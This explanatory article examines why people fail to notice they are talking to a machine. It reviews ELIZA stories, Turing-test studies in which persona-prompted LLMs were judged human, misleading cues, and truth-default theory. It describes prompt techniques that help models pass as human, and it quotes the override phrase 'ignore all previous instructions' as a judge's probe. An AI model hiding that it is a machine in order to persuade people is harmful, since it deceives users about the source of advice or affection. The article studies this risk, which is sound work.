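# Why People Fail to Notice They Are Talking to a Machine, and What This Means for Persuasion Risk

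## What it means to fail to notice a machine

People exchanging typed messages with a computer program sometimes mistake it for a human. Cases go back to the 1960s, when conversational programs ran on a handful of research computers. People who tried hard to expose those programs usually succeeded, but similar attempts often fail with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation. Businesses use LLMs to answer customers, and fraudsters use them to write to victims. On a dating site or discussion forum, a reader usually cannot directly check who or what wrote a message.

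Failing to notice a machine matters for persuasion because people judge a message partly by its source. Someone who does not know that a machine wrote a piece of medical advice, a restaurant review or a declaration of love cannot take that into account. However, even if people often fail to notice, that does not show how much more persuasive the machine is as a result.

### Four ways to miss it

"Fooled by a machine" covers several quite different states of mind.

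Often people never ask themselves whether they are talking to a machine. A tenant arranges a flat viewing by text with "Sophie" from the letting agency and turns up at the agreed hour without ever wondering whether Sophie is a person. The tenant fails to notice because she never considers the evidence, not because she misjudges it.

A person can also wonder whether they are talking to a machine and wrongly conclude that they are not. A man selling a bicycle online suspects that a keen buyer is a bot, then notices a spelling mistake and some slang and decides that no bot would write like that.

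Other people rightly suspect that they are talking to a machine, then talk themselves out of it. A woman notices that her new friend from a gardening forum answers long messages within seconds, even at four in the morning. She wonders whether the friend is a program, but decides that the friend has insomnia and types fast. Unlike the bicycle seller, she has good evidence, but she explains it away.

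Some people know they are dealing with a machine but respond as if to a human, like a customer who apologises to a support chatbot for taking so long to find his order number. It is debatable whether this counts as a failure to notice, since he has no false belief about what he is talking to. This section includes it mainly because writers often cite such behaviour as proof that people cannot tell the difference.

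The cases need different remedies. A clear label would probably have been enough for the tenant. The bicycle seller would also have benefited from a better idea of what machines can write. The gardener might explain away a label as she explained away the reply times, and the apologetic customer would learn nothing new from a label.

### ELIZA

Writers on this subject most often cite ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence at a remote typewriter, and the program typed a reply on the same machine. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explained in full how the program worked, with the stated aim of dispelling its magic.

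The program matched keywords without any model of what a sentence meant. It scanned the input from left to right for words in a small dictionary (the largest Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords). Keywords were ranked, so in "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" could outrank "I", and the program would reply "Who in particular are you thinking of" rather than give a dull echo of "I know". Each keyword had templates for cutting up the sentence, and each template had rules for building a reply from the pieces.

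Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The template (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words, divides it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate", "me". The corresponding rule for the reply is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 marks the slot for the third part, so the result is "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have handled any other verb the same way. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program typed a filler such as "Please go on", or a stored, reworked version of an earlier remark containing "my". It also cycled through the available rules to delay repetition.

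All of these rules sat in a script separate from the program. The famous script, DOCTOR, replied roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's words back as questions. This style suited the program because the user supplies the knowledge and insight that it lacks. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum argued that a reply that is hard to make sense of may even raise the speaker's opinion of the partner, because the speaker invents a cleverer reason for it. Once these explanations become too strained to sustain, the speaker's image of the partner may collapse all at once.

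The best-known story about what users believed concerns Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he added. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described users' reactions in darker terms, claiming that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024, who tried to identify these early users). Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read far more understanding into a program's output than the program has.

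That is an error about what the machine understands. The secretary knew she was using a machine, and she may not have been deluded about anything. She may have wanted privacy because her employer was standing behind her. Weizenbaum's 1967 paper reports that he told first-time users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem, to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never to step out of the role. People who then treated the program as a psychiatrist were doing as he had asked. The evidence is also thin. Berry and Ciston found that the well-known sample dialogue with a "young lady" exists in several versions, with signs that it was tidied before publication. They wondered for a time whether the women in these stories were composites, but have since become fairly sure of the secretary's name.

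One sentence in the 1966 paper does point to real confusion about identity. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no numbers and did not say what those subjects knew beforehand. The sentence appears among proposals for experiments that would let subjects believe a human was typing in another room, degrade the program step by step to see when the belief gave way, and vary the initial instruction. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for such research into how people interpret machines, and that the fame of DOCTOR obscured this purpose. Weizenbaum never carried out the research. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges who knew that one of their two partners was a machine picked a version of ELIZA as the human in 23% of games. That share is not negligible,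 but the judges identified the machine in most games. ELIZA's fame rests mainly on people who confided in it even though they knew it was a machine.

*A Turing Test Passed*, an undated account by Daniel Bobrow, describes a vice president at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman who mistook a version of the program DOCTOR for Bobrow himself. The vice president came in one Saturday morning hoping to use a computer for a sales demonstration. He found a note on the teletype with instructions to type his messages there and end each with a period. He assumed the line ran to Bobrow's home, but it was connected to DOCTOR, which answered his remarks about sales with questions about why he was unsure. Eventually he forgot a period, got no answer, and telephoned Bobrow, waking him up, to ask why he was being so "snotty". Bobrow needed some time to convince him that he had been typing to a computer. The vice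 president had found the replies strange, but he thought Bobrow was being rude.

*How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) describes a person who noticed machine-like behaviour and found a human explanation for it. As a student in Dublin in 1989, Humphrys connected an abusive ELIZA-style program to his account on an academic network, where it answered messages in his absence. A stranger at Drake University in Iowa argued with it for an hour and a half. He complained that it sounded like "a goddamn robot that repeats everything", but then supposed that Humphrys had stock phrases stored on some sort of control, and kept arguing. It is unclear from the log whether he really suspected a robot or only meant the word as an insult.

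### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Most of it is harmless and much of it is useful. A hidden identity matters to the extent that the message depends on who is speaking. The value of a proof or a bus timetable depends on its contents, not on who supplies it. But "I had the same operation and was walking within a week" is evidence only if the speaker had the operation. Much everyday advice also depends on the speaker, as does the influence of apparent agreement in an online discussion, where ten accounts that agree look like ten people who each thought about the question.

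Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of a model's ability to deceive, using "deceive" to mean causing someone to hold a false belief. In ordinary usage, deception must also be intended, and when the speaker is a machine, the operator who wrote its instructions may be the one who intends it. An operator can deceive people without having the machine state anything false about itself, for example by giving it a first name, a photograph and a pause before each reply. But people can also mistake a machine for a person when nobody meant to trick them, as the vice president at Bolt Beranek and Newman did.

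Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they could inspect. Hiding a machine's identity is manipulative when the influence depends on it. A rough test is whether the influence would persist if the person learned they had been talking to a machine. A prospective tenant who arranged a viewing through a chatbot would probably still want to see the flat, but a man who sent money to a woman who turned out to be a program would want it back. The test misses manipulation that doesn't depend on a hidden identity. A lonely user who knows that a companion app is software can still fall for flattery designed to keep him paying.

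### Tests in which the judge knows to look

Most measurements of whether people can recognise a machine come from versions of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge converses by text and must decide whether a partner, called a witness, is a human or a machine. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* reports that Turing expected that by 2000 the average judge would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. Researchers now use a stricter standard. Jones and Bergen, for example, count a machine as passing only if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human.

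Turing's original game has three parties. In Jones and Bergen's version, the judge sees a split screen with a human witness on one side and a machine on the other, messages both for up to five minutes, then decides which is the human. In the two-party form, the judge decides whether a single witness is a human or a machine. Jones and Bergen give two reasons to expect the three-party form to be harder for a machine to pass. The judge can compare the machine with a person instead of a general idea of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one of the witnesses is a machine, whereas a two-party judge might give the same verdict to every witness.

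In a third arrangement, the displaced Turing test, people judge conversations they did not take part in. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 people each read 50 transcripts of earlier two-party games and decide whether each witness was a human or a machine. These readers could not follow up on a suspicious answer or see how long a reply took. Most people on social media are in a similar position, because they read far more exchanges than they join.

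In all these forms, the judge knows that a machine may be present, whereas the tenant did not. A Turing test can measure how often people misjudge a machine once they are wondering whether it is one, but not how often they would have wondered without being prompted. Humphrys made much the same point about his own program. Fellow students and forewarned friends chatted to it for amusement, and only a stranger with no warning was completely fooled. People are therefore likely to detect machines better in a test than in ordinary life, although a test may give them only five minutes, and in ordinary life someone with doubts can ask for a phone call.

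A judge's hit rate is the share of machines the judge correctly calls machines, and the false alarm rate is the share of humans the judge wrongly calls machines. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge who called everybody a machine would have a perfect hit rate. In the live games that Rathi and colleagues used, judges had a hit rate of 60%. They were right about 71% of the human witnesses, so their false alarm rate was 29%. The AI witnesses ranged from ELIZA to a modern model with elaborate instructions, so the 60% averages over easy and hard cases. In the three-party game, each rate determines the other, because a judge who takes the machine for the human also takes the human for the machine.

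How often a verdict of "machine" is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of machines among the partners a person meets in a given setting. In that study, 395 of the 616 games had an AI witness, a base rate of 64%. At the judges' hit and false alarm rates, that works out to about 237 correct verdicts of "machine" and 64 mistaken ones, so nearly four in five were correct. If the same judges had the same hit and false alarm rates on a forum where one partner in twenty was a machine, then among 1,000 partners they would catch 30 of the 50 machines and mistake about 276 of the 950 humans for machines. About nine in ten of their "machine" verdicts would be wrong.

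Where machines are rare, judges would learn to accuse less often, which would lower both their hit rate and their false alarms. The tenant is the extreme case, since she accuses nobody and so catches no machines. Her habit does little harm while machines are rare, and it spares her from being rude to people. The harm grows as machines become more common, and she usually can't tell how common they are.

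## How well people do when they are told to look

The tenant would presumably do better if someone warned her that Sophie might be a machine. Turing tests give some idea of how much better, because the judges are warned and their only task is to identify the machine. Anyone who can't identify it under those conditions is unlikely to do so while arranging a flat viewing.

### Three-party games

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the journal version of the experiment in which judges mistook ELIZA for the human in 23% of games. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as a judge and four as a human witness. A typical game lasted a little over four minutes and had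 eight messages, none longer than 300 characters.

The researchers gave the LLMs two kinds of instructions. With a minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and they added useful background, such as recent news. With a persona prompt, they also gave the model a human character and writing style to adopt, in this case those of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

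With the persona prompt, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so they did worse than chance. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. With only the minimal prompt, they picked GPT-4.5 in 36% of games and LLaMa in 38%. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in 21% of games with the minimal prompt, no more often than they picked ELIZA.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, the figure would have been about 50%, so they were detecting a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses but misinterpreting it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than an actual person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told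 to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

The students were better judges than the Prolific workers. They picked the persona-prompted LLaMa as the human in 45% of games, compared with 65% on Prolific, and GPT-4.5 in 69%, compared with 76%. Their human witnesses were fellow students, so they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the students did better with almost every line of questioning.

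Five minutes may be too short to tell a person from a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games on Prolific in which everyone had to keep talking for fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa had scored 65% in the shorter Prolific games, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, although a drop of that size could be chance. Judges still did no better than guessing against either LLM.

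A Finnish experiment weakens the reassuring idea that a model needs a person to work out how to seem human. The large effect of the persona prompt suggests this idea, and Bergen made roughly the same point in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's news release about the study. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a prompt that would let a language model answer credibly as a human. Its suggestions were to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and the odd inconsistency, and to avoid lists, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too quickly. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

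The researchers expected the model to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal language. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. In the new test, 36 people each put questions to a human and to the model and saw both answers side by side. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right and 16 were wrong. The other three gave their verdict the lowest confidence rating, which the researchers counted as undecided. With so few judges, this result cannot rule out a modest ability to spot the model (a true success rate of 60% would fit it), but it gives no sign that Finnish helped the judges.

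### Sensitivity and bias

The share of correct verdicts depends both on how well judges can tell humans from machines and on how readily they say "machine". In the two-party games that Rathi and colleagues analysed, live judges were right 64% of the time. But 64% of the witnesses were machines, so a judge who called every witness a machine would have scored the same.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates ability from readiness. It uses the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and converts each with a function called z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.50) is 0, larger proportions give positive numbers and smaller ones give negative numbers. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two positions:

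d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The criterion, written c, measures bias:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

If d' is 0, the judge says "machine" equally often for humans and machines, and so cannot tell them apart. An unbiased judge with a d' of 1 would be right about 69% of the time, and one with a d' of 2 about 84% of the time. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to say "machine", and a negative c means the judge says it readily.

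The live judges' hit rate of 0.60 and false alarm rate of 0.29 have z values of about 0.253 and −0.553, so d' is 0.253 + 0.553, or about 0.81. The criterion is −0.5 × (0.253 − 0.553), or about 0.15. The judges had some ability to tell machines from humans, equivalent to about 66% correct for an unbiased judge. They also leaned slightly towards calling witnesses human, although most of the witnesses were machines.

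The 50 people who only read transcripts identified 53% of the AI witnesses and 73% of the humans, for a d' of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.27. Their overall accuracy was 60%, and the gap between them and the live judges was small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study by the same group found a gap of 16 percentage points, but its readers and live judges came from different populations. Taking part in the conversation helped surprisingly little, and Rathi and colleagues suggest that the judges may not have known which questions to ask.

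These averages also hide very large differences between the machines. The readers' hit rates for the four AI witnesses that appeared most often, each combined with the readers' overall false alarm rate of 0.27, give the following values:

| AI witness | Hit rate | d' |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 88% | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o, told only to persuade the judge that it was human | 70% | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o, told to be sarcastic and moody | 36% | 0.25 |
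| GPT-4o, told to write informally and make spelling mistakes | 16% | −0.38 |

The three versions of GPT-4o differ only in their instructions. Readers recognized the first as a machine most of the time, but they judged the last to be human in 84% of their verdicts, a higher rate than for real humans. A single figure for "how well people detect AI" therefore depends heavily on which machines the researchers included.

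Knowing about LLMs did not noticeably help. Rathi and colleagues found that transcript readers' ratings of their knowledge of LLMs, their experience with them and their own accuracy did not predict how accurate they were. The readers also did not improve over their 50 transcripts, though nobody told them which verdicts were right. Among live judges in the three-party games, Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age, knowledge of LLMs or frequency of chatbot use. Both studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Neither specifically recruited experts or let judges practise with feedback, so some people may be good at this or able to learn it.

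### Cues that point the wrong way

In one live game that Rathi and colleagues describe, the judge was completely confident that a human witness was an AI, partly because the witness had brought chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party with friends ("Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving"). In another, the judge was just as certain that GPT-4o was human, because it used texting abbreviations like "hbu" and "prob".

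Most judges look for evidence of this kind. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk 61% of the time and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style or how smoothly the conversation had gone, and many could only report a gut feeling. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and the models have learned from that writing.

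The Finnish experiment shows most clearly which cues helped. Judges had to give a verdict and a reason after every question, which produced 178 verdicts. Segersven and Henttonen grouped these by the main reason given, then scored each group by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. A score of 1 means every verdict was right, and guessing would score 0 on average.

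| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Selfhood: memories, feelings, tastes, routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language: slang, grammar, typos, choice of words | 58 | −0.35 |
| Technical probes: known or presumed limits and habits of LLMs | 24 | 0.29 |
| Situation: access to the physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Sequence: consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges looked first at language, which misled them far more often than it helped. In 23 cases the judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one exchange a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think. The judge picked the second as the human because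 that answer had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

Judges did better when they relied on signs of a personal self or on technical probes based on what they knew about LLMs. The advantage of technical probes is uncertain because it rests on 24 verdicts and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The two researchers who sorted the verdicts by cue at first disagreed about 69 of the 178, so the categories are also fairly rough. Still, the poor results for judges who relied on language are hard to attribute to noise. Judges who had relied on selfhood at some point were less confident in their final verdicts, even though that cue worked better.

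Language is normally a good cue for detecting when one person is imitating another. Segersven and Henttonen report that language had consistently been the most accurate cue in games where outsiders tried to pass as members of a community. Local slang separates insiders from outsiders because it is hard to pick up without living among the people who use it. But an LLM can learn slang from text and will use it on request. Typos and warmth are also unreliable signs of a human, since one line in a prompt can produce either. Anyone who wants to run a deceptive chatbot can look up what people regard as signs of a machine and tell the model to avoid them.

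It may be harder to get a model to talk convincingly about personal experience. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Even so, the judges in their own study scored 0.14 for selfhood, only a little better than guessing.

Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they did something that people rarely do in conversation, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to "ignore all previous instructions". The tricks themselves may not be what helped, because the few judges who tried them may have been better judges anyway. Judges also did well when they decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. This sign may become less reliable, since the prompt that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish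 test already included statements that the model did not know everything and could forget details.

Judges also mistook machines for people when the machines did not behave as they thought an AI would. Some judges who thought ELIZA was the human said that it had been sarcastic, or that they did not think an AI would be so rude. The vice president at Bolt Beranek and Newman had made a similar inference from DOCTOR's replies in the 1960s, though he had no expectation that an AI would be polite.

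People's picture of AI can also be out of date. When they fail to spot a machine, either they miss the signs in its text or the text no longer contains any. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed each of 3,824 people a short story about a situation such as a deception or a misunderstanding, followed by two correct answers to a question about it, one from a human and one from a GPT model. Half of the participants had to find the AI's answer and half the human's. With GPT-4, their d', which is 0 at chance, was 1.36 for finding the AI and 1.10 for finding the human. With GPT-5, these scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27.

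A simple statistical model that used twelve features of the text, such as length, typos and punctuation, could still separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with about 93%. GPT-5 itself, when asked to judge the pairs, also did far better than people, with a d' of about 2. People did worse partly because they still gave a good deal of weight to length, which had been a good clue when GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than human ones. GPT-5's answers were about as long as human ones and differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typos. Frequent chatbot users had adjusted somewhat and were better at finding GPT-5's answers, an exception to the finding that familiarity makes no difference.

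This experiment used single written answers, not conversations, and nobody had asked the models to pass for human. A model with a persona prompt could easily drop the extra punctuation and add some typos. The 93% shows how much evidence people missed in these texts, but a model trying to pass for human would leave readers less evidence to find.

### Tests in which people did better

Judges have done much better in some experiments. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), 36 of 37 judges at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in a three-party test. In a comparison test, only 43% of another 37 judges correctly told a woman from a man pretending to be one. Temtsin and colleagues argue that researchers who limit the test to five minutes mistake Turing's prediction for a rule of the game. They set no time limit,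 and their judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine.

The prompt is a more likely explanation for the difference than time, however. Judges in this experiment were no more accurate in longer games than in shorter ones, and Jones and Bergen's judges had fifteen minutes and still failed. The prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors. Formality is one of the traits people most readily associate with AI, and formal prose full of mistakes may seem even stranger. The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, which a model can't do just by writing text. Unless the chat software added a delay, as it did in the San Diego experiments, the speed of the replies could have shown judges that they were talking to a machine.

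GPT-4-Turbo is also an older model than GPT-4.5. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges correctly chose the human 79% of the time when the alternative was GPT-4o with the minimal prompt. The 97% success rate against GPT-4-Turbo, a comparable model with a poor disguise, is higher, but it does not contradict their results for well-disguised models.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and LLMs in three-minute group chats of four, then asked everyone to name the humans. The 17 human participants had an accuracy of 72%, which the paper describes as the share of answers that named all the humans in the room and nobody else. That would be far above the one in eight expected from random guessing. But only half of the partners whom people named as human were human, which is hard to reconcile with so many perfect answers.

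The figures fit together better if the 72% is a share of individual partners. In that case about 28% of the partners were human, and someone who named no one as human would also have scored 72%. The participants' d' would have been about 1.1, somewhat better than the 0.81 of the live judges in the two-party games.

The machines in the Turing Hotel were also fairly easy to spot. They were small models that anyone can download, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. They sent around three and a half times as many messages as the humans, and their messages were more than three times as long on average. The humans wrote about five words at a time and made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Thirteen of the 17 people had a background in computing, but the groups with other backgrounds were too small to show whether that helped.

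Di Maio and colleagues also summarise Human or Not, an online game that drew over 1.5 million players in its first month. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. The bots had personas, with backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections. Players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot, the same hit rate as the live judges in Rathi and colleagues' study.

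In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions. The discussions in each pair followed the same post and had the same length and structure, but one was real and an LLM had written the other. People picked the real one 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o had written the imitation and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. The prompt asked the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no particular character. This fits the San Diego results without a persona prompt, where judges chose the human over GPT-4.5 in 64% of games and over LLaMa in 62%.

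The readers who did best, with at least 80% right, mostly said that they recognised the artificial comments by their tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour. Others noticed that the comments were too agreeable or explained too much. Some said that the artificial comments were too long, even though the models were instructed to match the word counts of the real ones. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the artificial comments contained less information in the same number of words. A persona prompt is meant to correct most of the other faults. Differences in prompting probably explain more of the disagreement between studies than differences in conversation length do.

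In nearly all of these tests the witnesses are strangers, so the judge has little to go on besides style and general knowledge. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who knew the person being imitated, which should make the imitation easier to recognise. The system imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends and colleagues chatted with him and with the system and had to say which was really him. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to distinguish the result from chance. People did no better when the impostor was another friend, even though a correct guess earned them $5; they were right in 17 of 30 rounds.

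However, the rules kept them from using their best test, which was to ask about their shared past. Each round had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to prevent questions like what one player had given the other for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite the Individual Turing Test, a study in which imitations of a person's messages fooled strangers much more easily than acquaintances. Outside the game, a suspicious friend could ask about the birthday present, although a system with ten years of messages to search might well find the answer.

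## Why the question seldom comes up in ordinary life

Judges in a Turing test know that a machine may be present. In *The Turing test isn't won by machines, it's lost by humans*, Smerity compares the test to a magic show, where the audience expects a trick, and ordinary life to a street with pickpockets, where the victim has no warning and neither the time nor the inclination to examine what is going on. Smerity calls this second situation a "blind Turing test". Even if one person exposes the machine, the next person it talks to may never hear about it.

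A blind test is hard to justify because it requires researchers to deceive people about what they are taking part in. Communication researchers know much more about why people seldom wonder whether someone is lying to them, which is a similar problem.

### The truth default

Most of what people tell each other is honest, and most listeners believe it without considering that it might not be. Levine (2014), a communication researcher, built truth-default theory on these two observations. The truth default is a passive presumption that a message is honest. Listeners hold it when the possibility of deceit never occurs to them, and they return to it when they have a doubt but find too little evidence for it.

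Levine distinguishes the default from truth bias, the share of messages that people judge honest. Researchers usually measure truth bias by asking people whether a message is honest, and the question itself makes them think of lying. Levine therefore expects people to believe even more when nobody asks. He cites an experiment by David Clare, who presented people with true and false statements, some plausible and some not. Some participants first judged whether the speaker was honest, while others first listed whatever they were thinking. Fewer than 5% of the second group mentioned honesty or deception. The figure is only a rough guide, because some may have had doubts they didn't write down and Clare had not yet published the work.

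A better parallel to the unnoticed machine is the confederate, an assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment. Many experiments use confederates, and Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, observes that real participants "almost never suspect" them. People asked to tell lies from truths are right about 54% of the time, but they detect almost no confederates. Like the tenant who texted with "Sophie" from the letting agency, these participants have a false belief about who someone is, and nobody prompts them to examine it.

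People leave the default only when something prompts them to, which Levine calls a trigger. He gives five examples: an apparent motive to deceive, a dishonest manner, a message that contradicts itself, a message that contradicts what the listener knows, and a warning from a third party. The tenant encountered none of these. She had no reason to think that a letting agency would pretend to employ a person, the messages were polite and consistent, and the address was correct. ELIZA constantly produced triggers because it lost track of what people had said, but an LLM arranging a flat viewing may not produce any.

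A trigger also has to be strong enough, and the theory has two thresholds. Listeners become suspicious and start looking for evidence once a trigger passes the lower one. They conclude that the speaker is deceiving them only once the higher one is passed. Levine doesn't put a number on either threshold. He says suspicion cannot last indefinitely, so a listener who never finds enough evidence eventually goes back to believing the speaker.

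The man selling a bicycle and the woman from the gardening forum reached only the lower threshold, and the tenant reached neither.

In *When to believe lies*, an op-ed for IAI, Levine calls checking every piece of incoming information "an unthinkable burden". He considers the default of believing others useful both for this reason and because most people are honest most of the time. The drawback is that people usually discover a deception late, through a confession or outside evidence. The vice president in Bobrow's story, for example, learned that he had been typing to a program only when he telephoned the man he thought he was typing to.

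There is fairly good evidence that an apparent motive to lie triggers suspicion. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, a 2020 experiment, participants judged three statements about sexual harassment. Most of those who had no background information believed all three. Information that suggested a motive to lie made participants more sceptical, except when a statement scored high on qualities that psychologists associate with accounts of real events. If the same holds for machines, readers may believe a model that writes detailed and natural accounts, even when they can see why someone would want to deceive them.

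### Objections to the theory

Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* (short for "Adaptive Lie Detector") that people believe others because it is a sensible guess, not because belief is a fixed starting point. He proposes that people combine evidence about a particular statement with what they know about the situation. Evidence about the statement is usually weak, so they rely on the situation, and in daily life most people tell the truth. The theory predicts that people will lean towards disbelief where they expect lies, and Street cites research in which police officers did so. He also cites experiments in which people disbelieved statements as quickly and effortlessly as others believed them, although disbelief should take longer if belief automatically came first.

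In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary on his website, Levine says that he, by contrast, has never seen a lean towards disbelief in his own data. He recalls that participants in his first experiment still leaned towards belief when he and his colleague had made them highly suspicious.

Street also objects that the open-ended list of triggers makes the theory hard to test. If someone becomes suspicious for a reason not on the list, a defender of the theory can add it. The criticism seems fair, although Street also calls the theory a useful framework that draws together decades of work. Levine and Street later compared their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

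Street's and Levine's theories predict different reactions as machines become more common. Suppose the users of a dating site learn that half of its accounts are bots. Street's theory predicts that they will start to lean towards "bot" even when a message is unremarkable, while Levine's predicts that they will keep assuming they are talking to people until something triggers a doubt. But the news could itself be a trigger, as a warning from a third party, and then both theories predict more suspicion.

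Some research suggests that people are already less trusting online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. However, asking people to rate a claim as true or false prompts them to doubt it, so the finding doesn't show that they would question the claim on their own.

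Applying a theory about honesty to machines is also a stretch. Sophie gave an accurate viewing time, and perhaps no message ever stated that Sophie was human, so the tenant supplied that belief herself. Such a belief may be harder to dislodge than trust in a statement, because until recently almost anything that answered a text message sensibly was a person. People's acceptance of the research confederates suggests that they take identity for granted as readily as honesty, but those confederates were human.

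### When it is reasonable not to ask

The tenant's habit of never wondering can be a good policy. Suppose she were as good at detecting machines as the live judges in the two-party Turing tests, with a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.29. The chance that her verdict of "machine" is right depends on the base rate:

chance that "machine" is right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

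If one partner in five is a machine, this is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.232), or about 34%. The table also compares what her overall accuracy would be if she judged every partner and if she assumed everyone was human.

| Machines among partners | "Machine" verdicts that are right | Right overall if she judges | Right overall if she never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 67% | 66% | 50% |
| One in five | 34% | 69% | 80% |
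| One in fifty | 4% | 71% | 98% |

The two policies do equally well when about a third of partners are machines. When the share is lower, never asking leads to fewer errors. Levine makes the same argument about lies, using a model he developed with Hee Sun Park. The model calculates overall accuracy by multiplying people's accuracy on truths by the share of messages that are true, doing the same for lies, and adding the results. People who believe nearly every message therefore score well when nearly all messages are honest.

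She could do better than either policy by accusing only the most suspicious partners. For a judge who wants as few errors as possible, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

c = ln[(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] ÷ d'

where ln is the natural logarithm and d' is the judge's sensitivity, about 0.81 here. At one machine in five, c comes to about 1.7. A judge with that criterion would catch only about 9% of the machines and wrongly accuse about 2% of the humans. At one in fifty, c is about 4.8, and the judge would catch roughly five machines in a million. With such weak evidence and so few machines, the best policy is practically the same as never raising the question.

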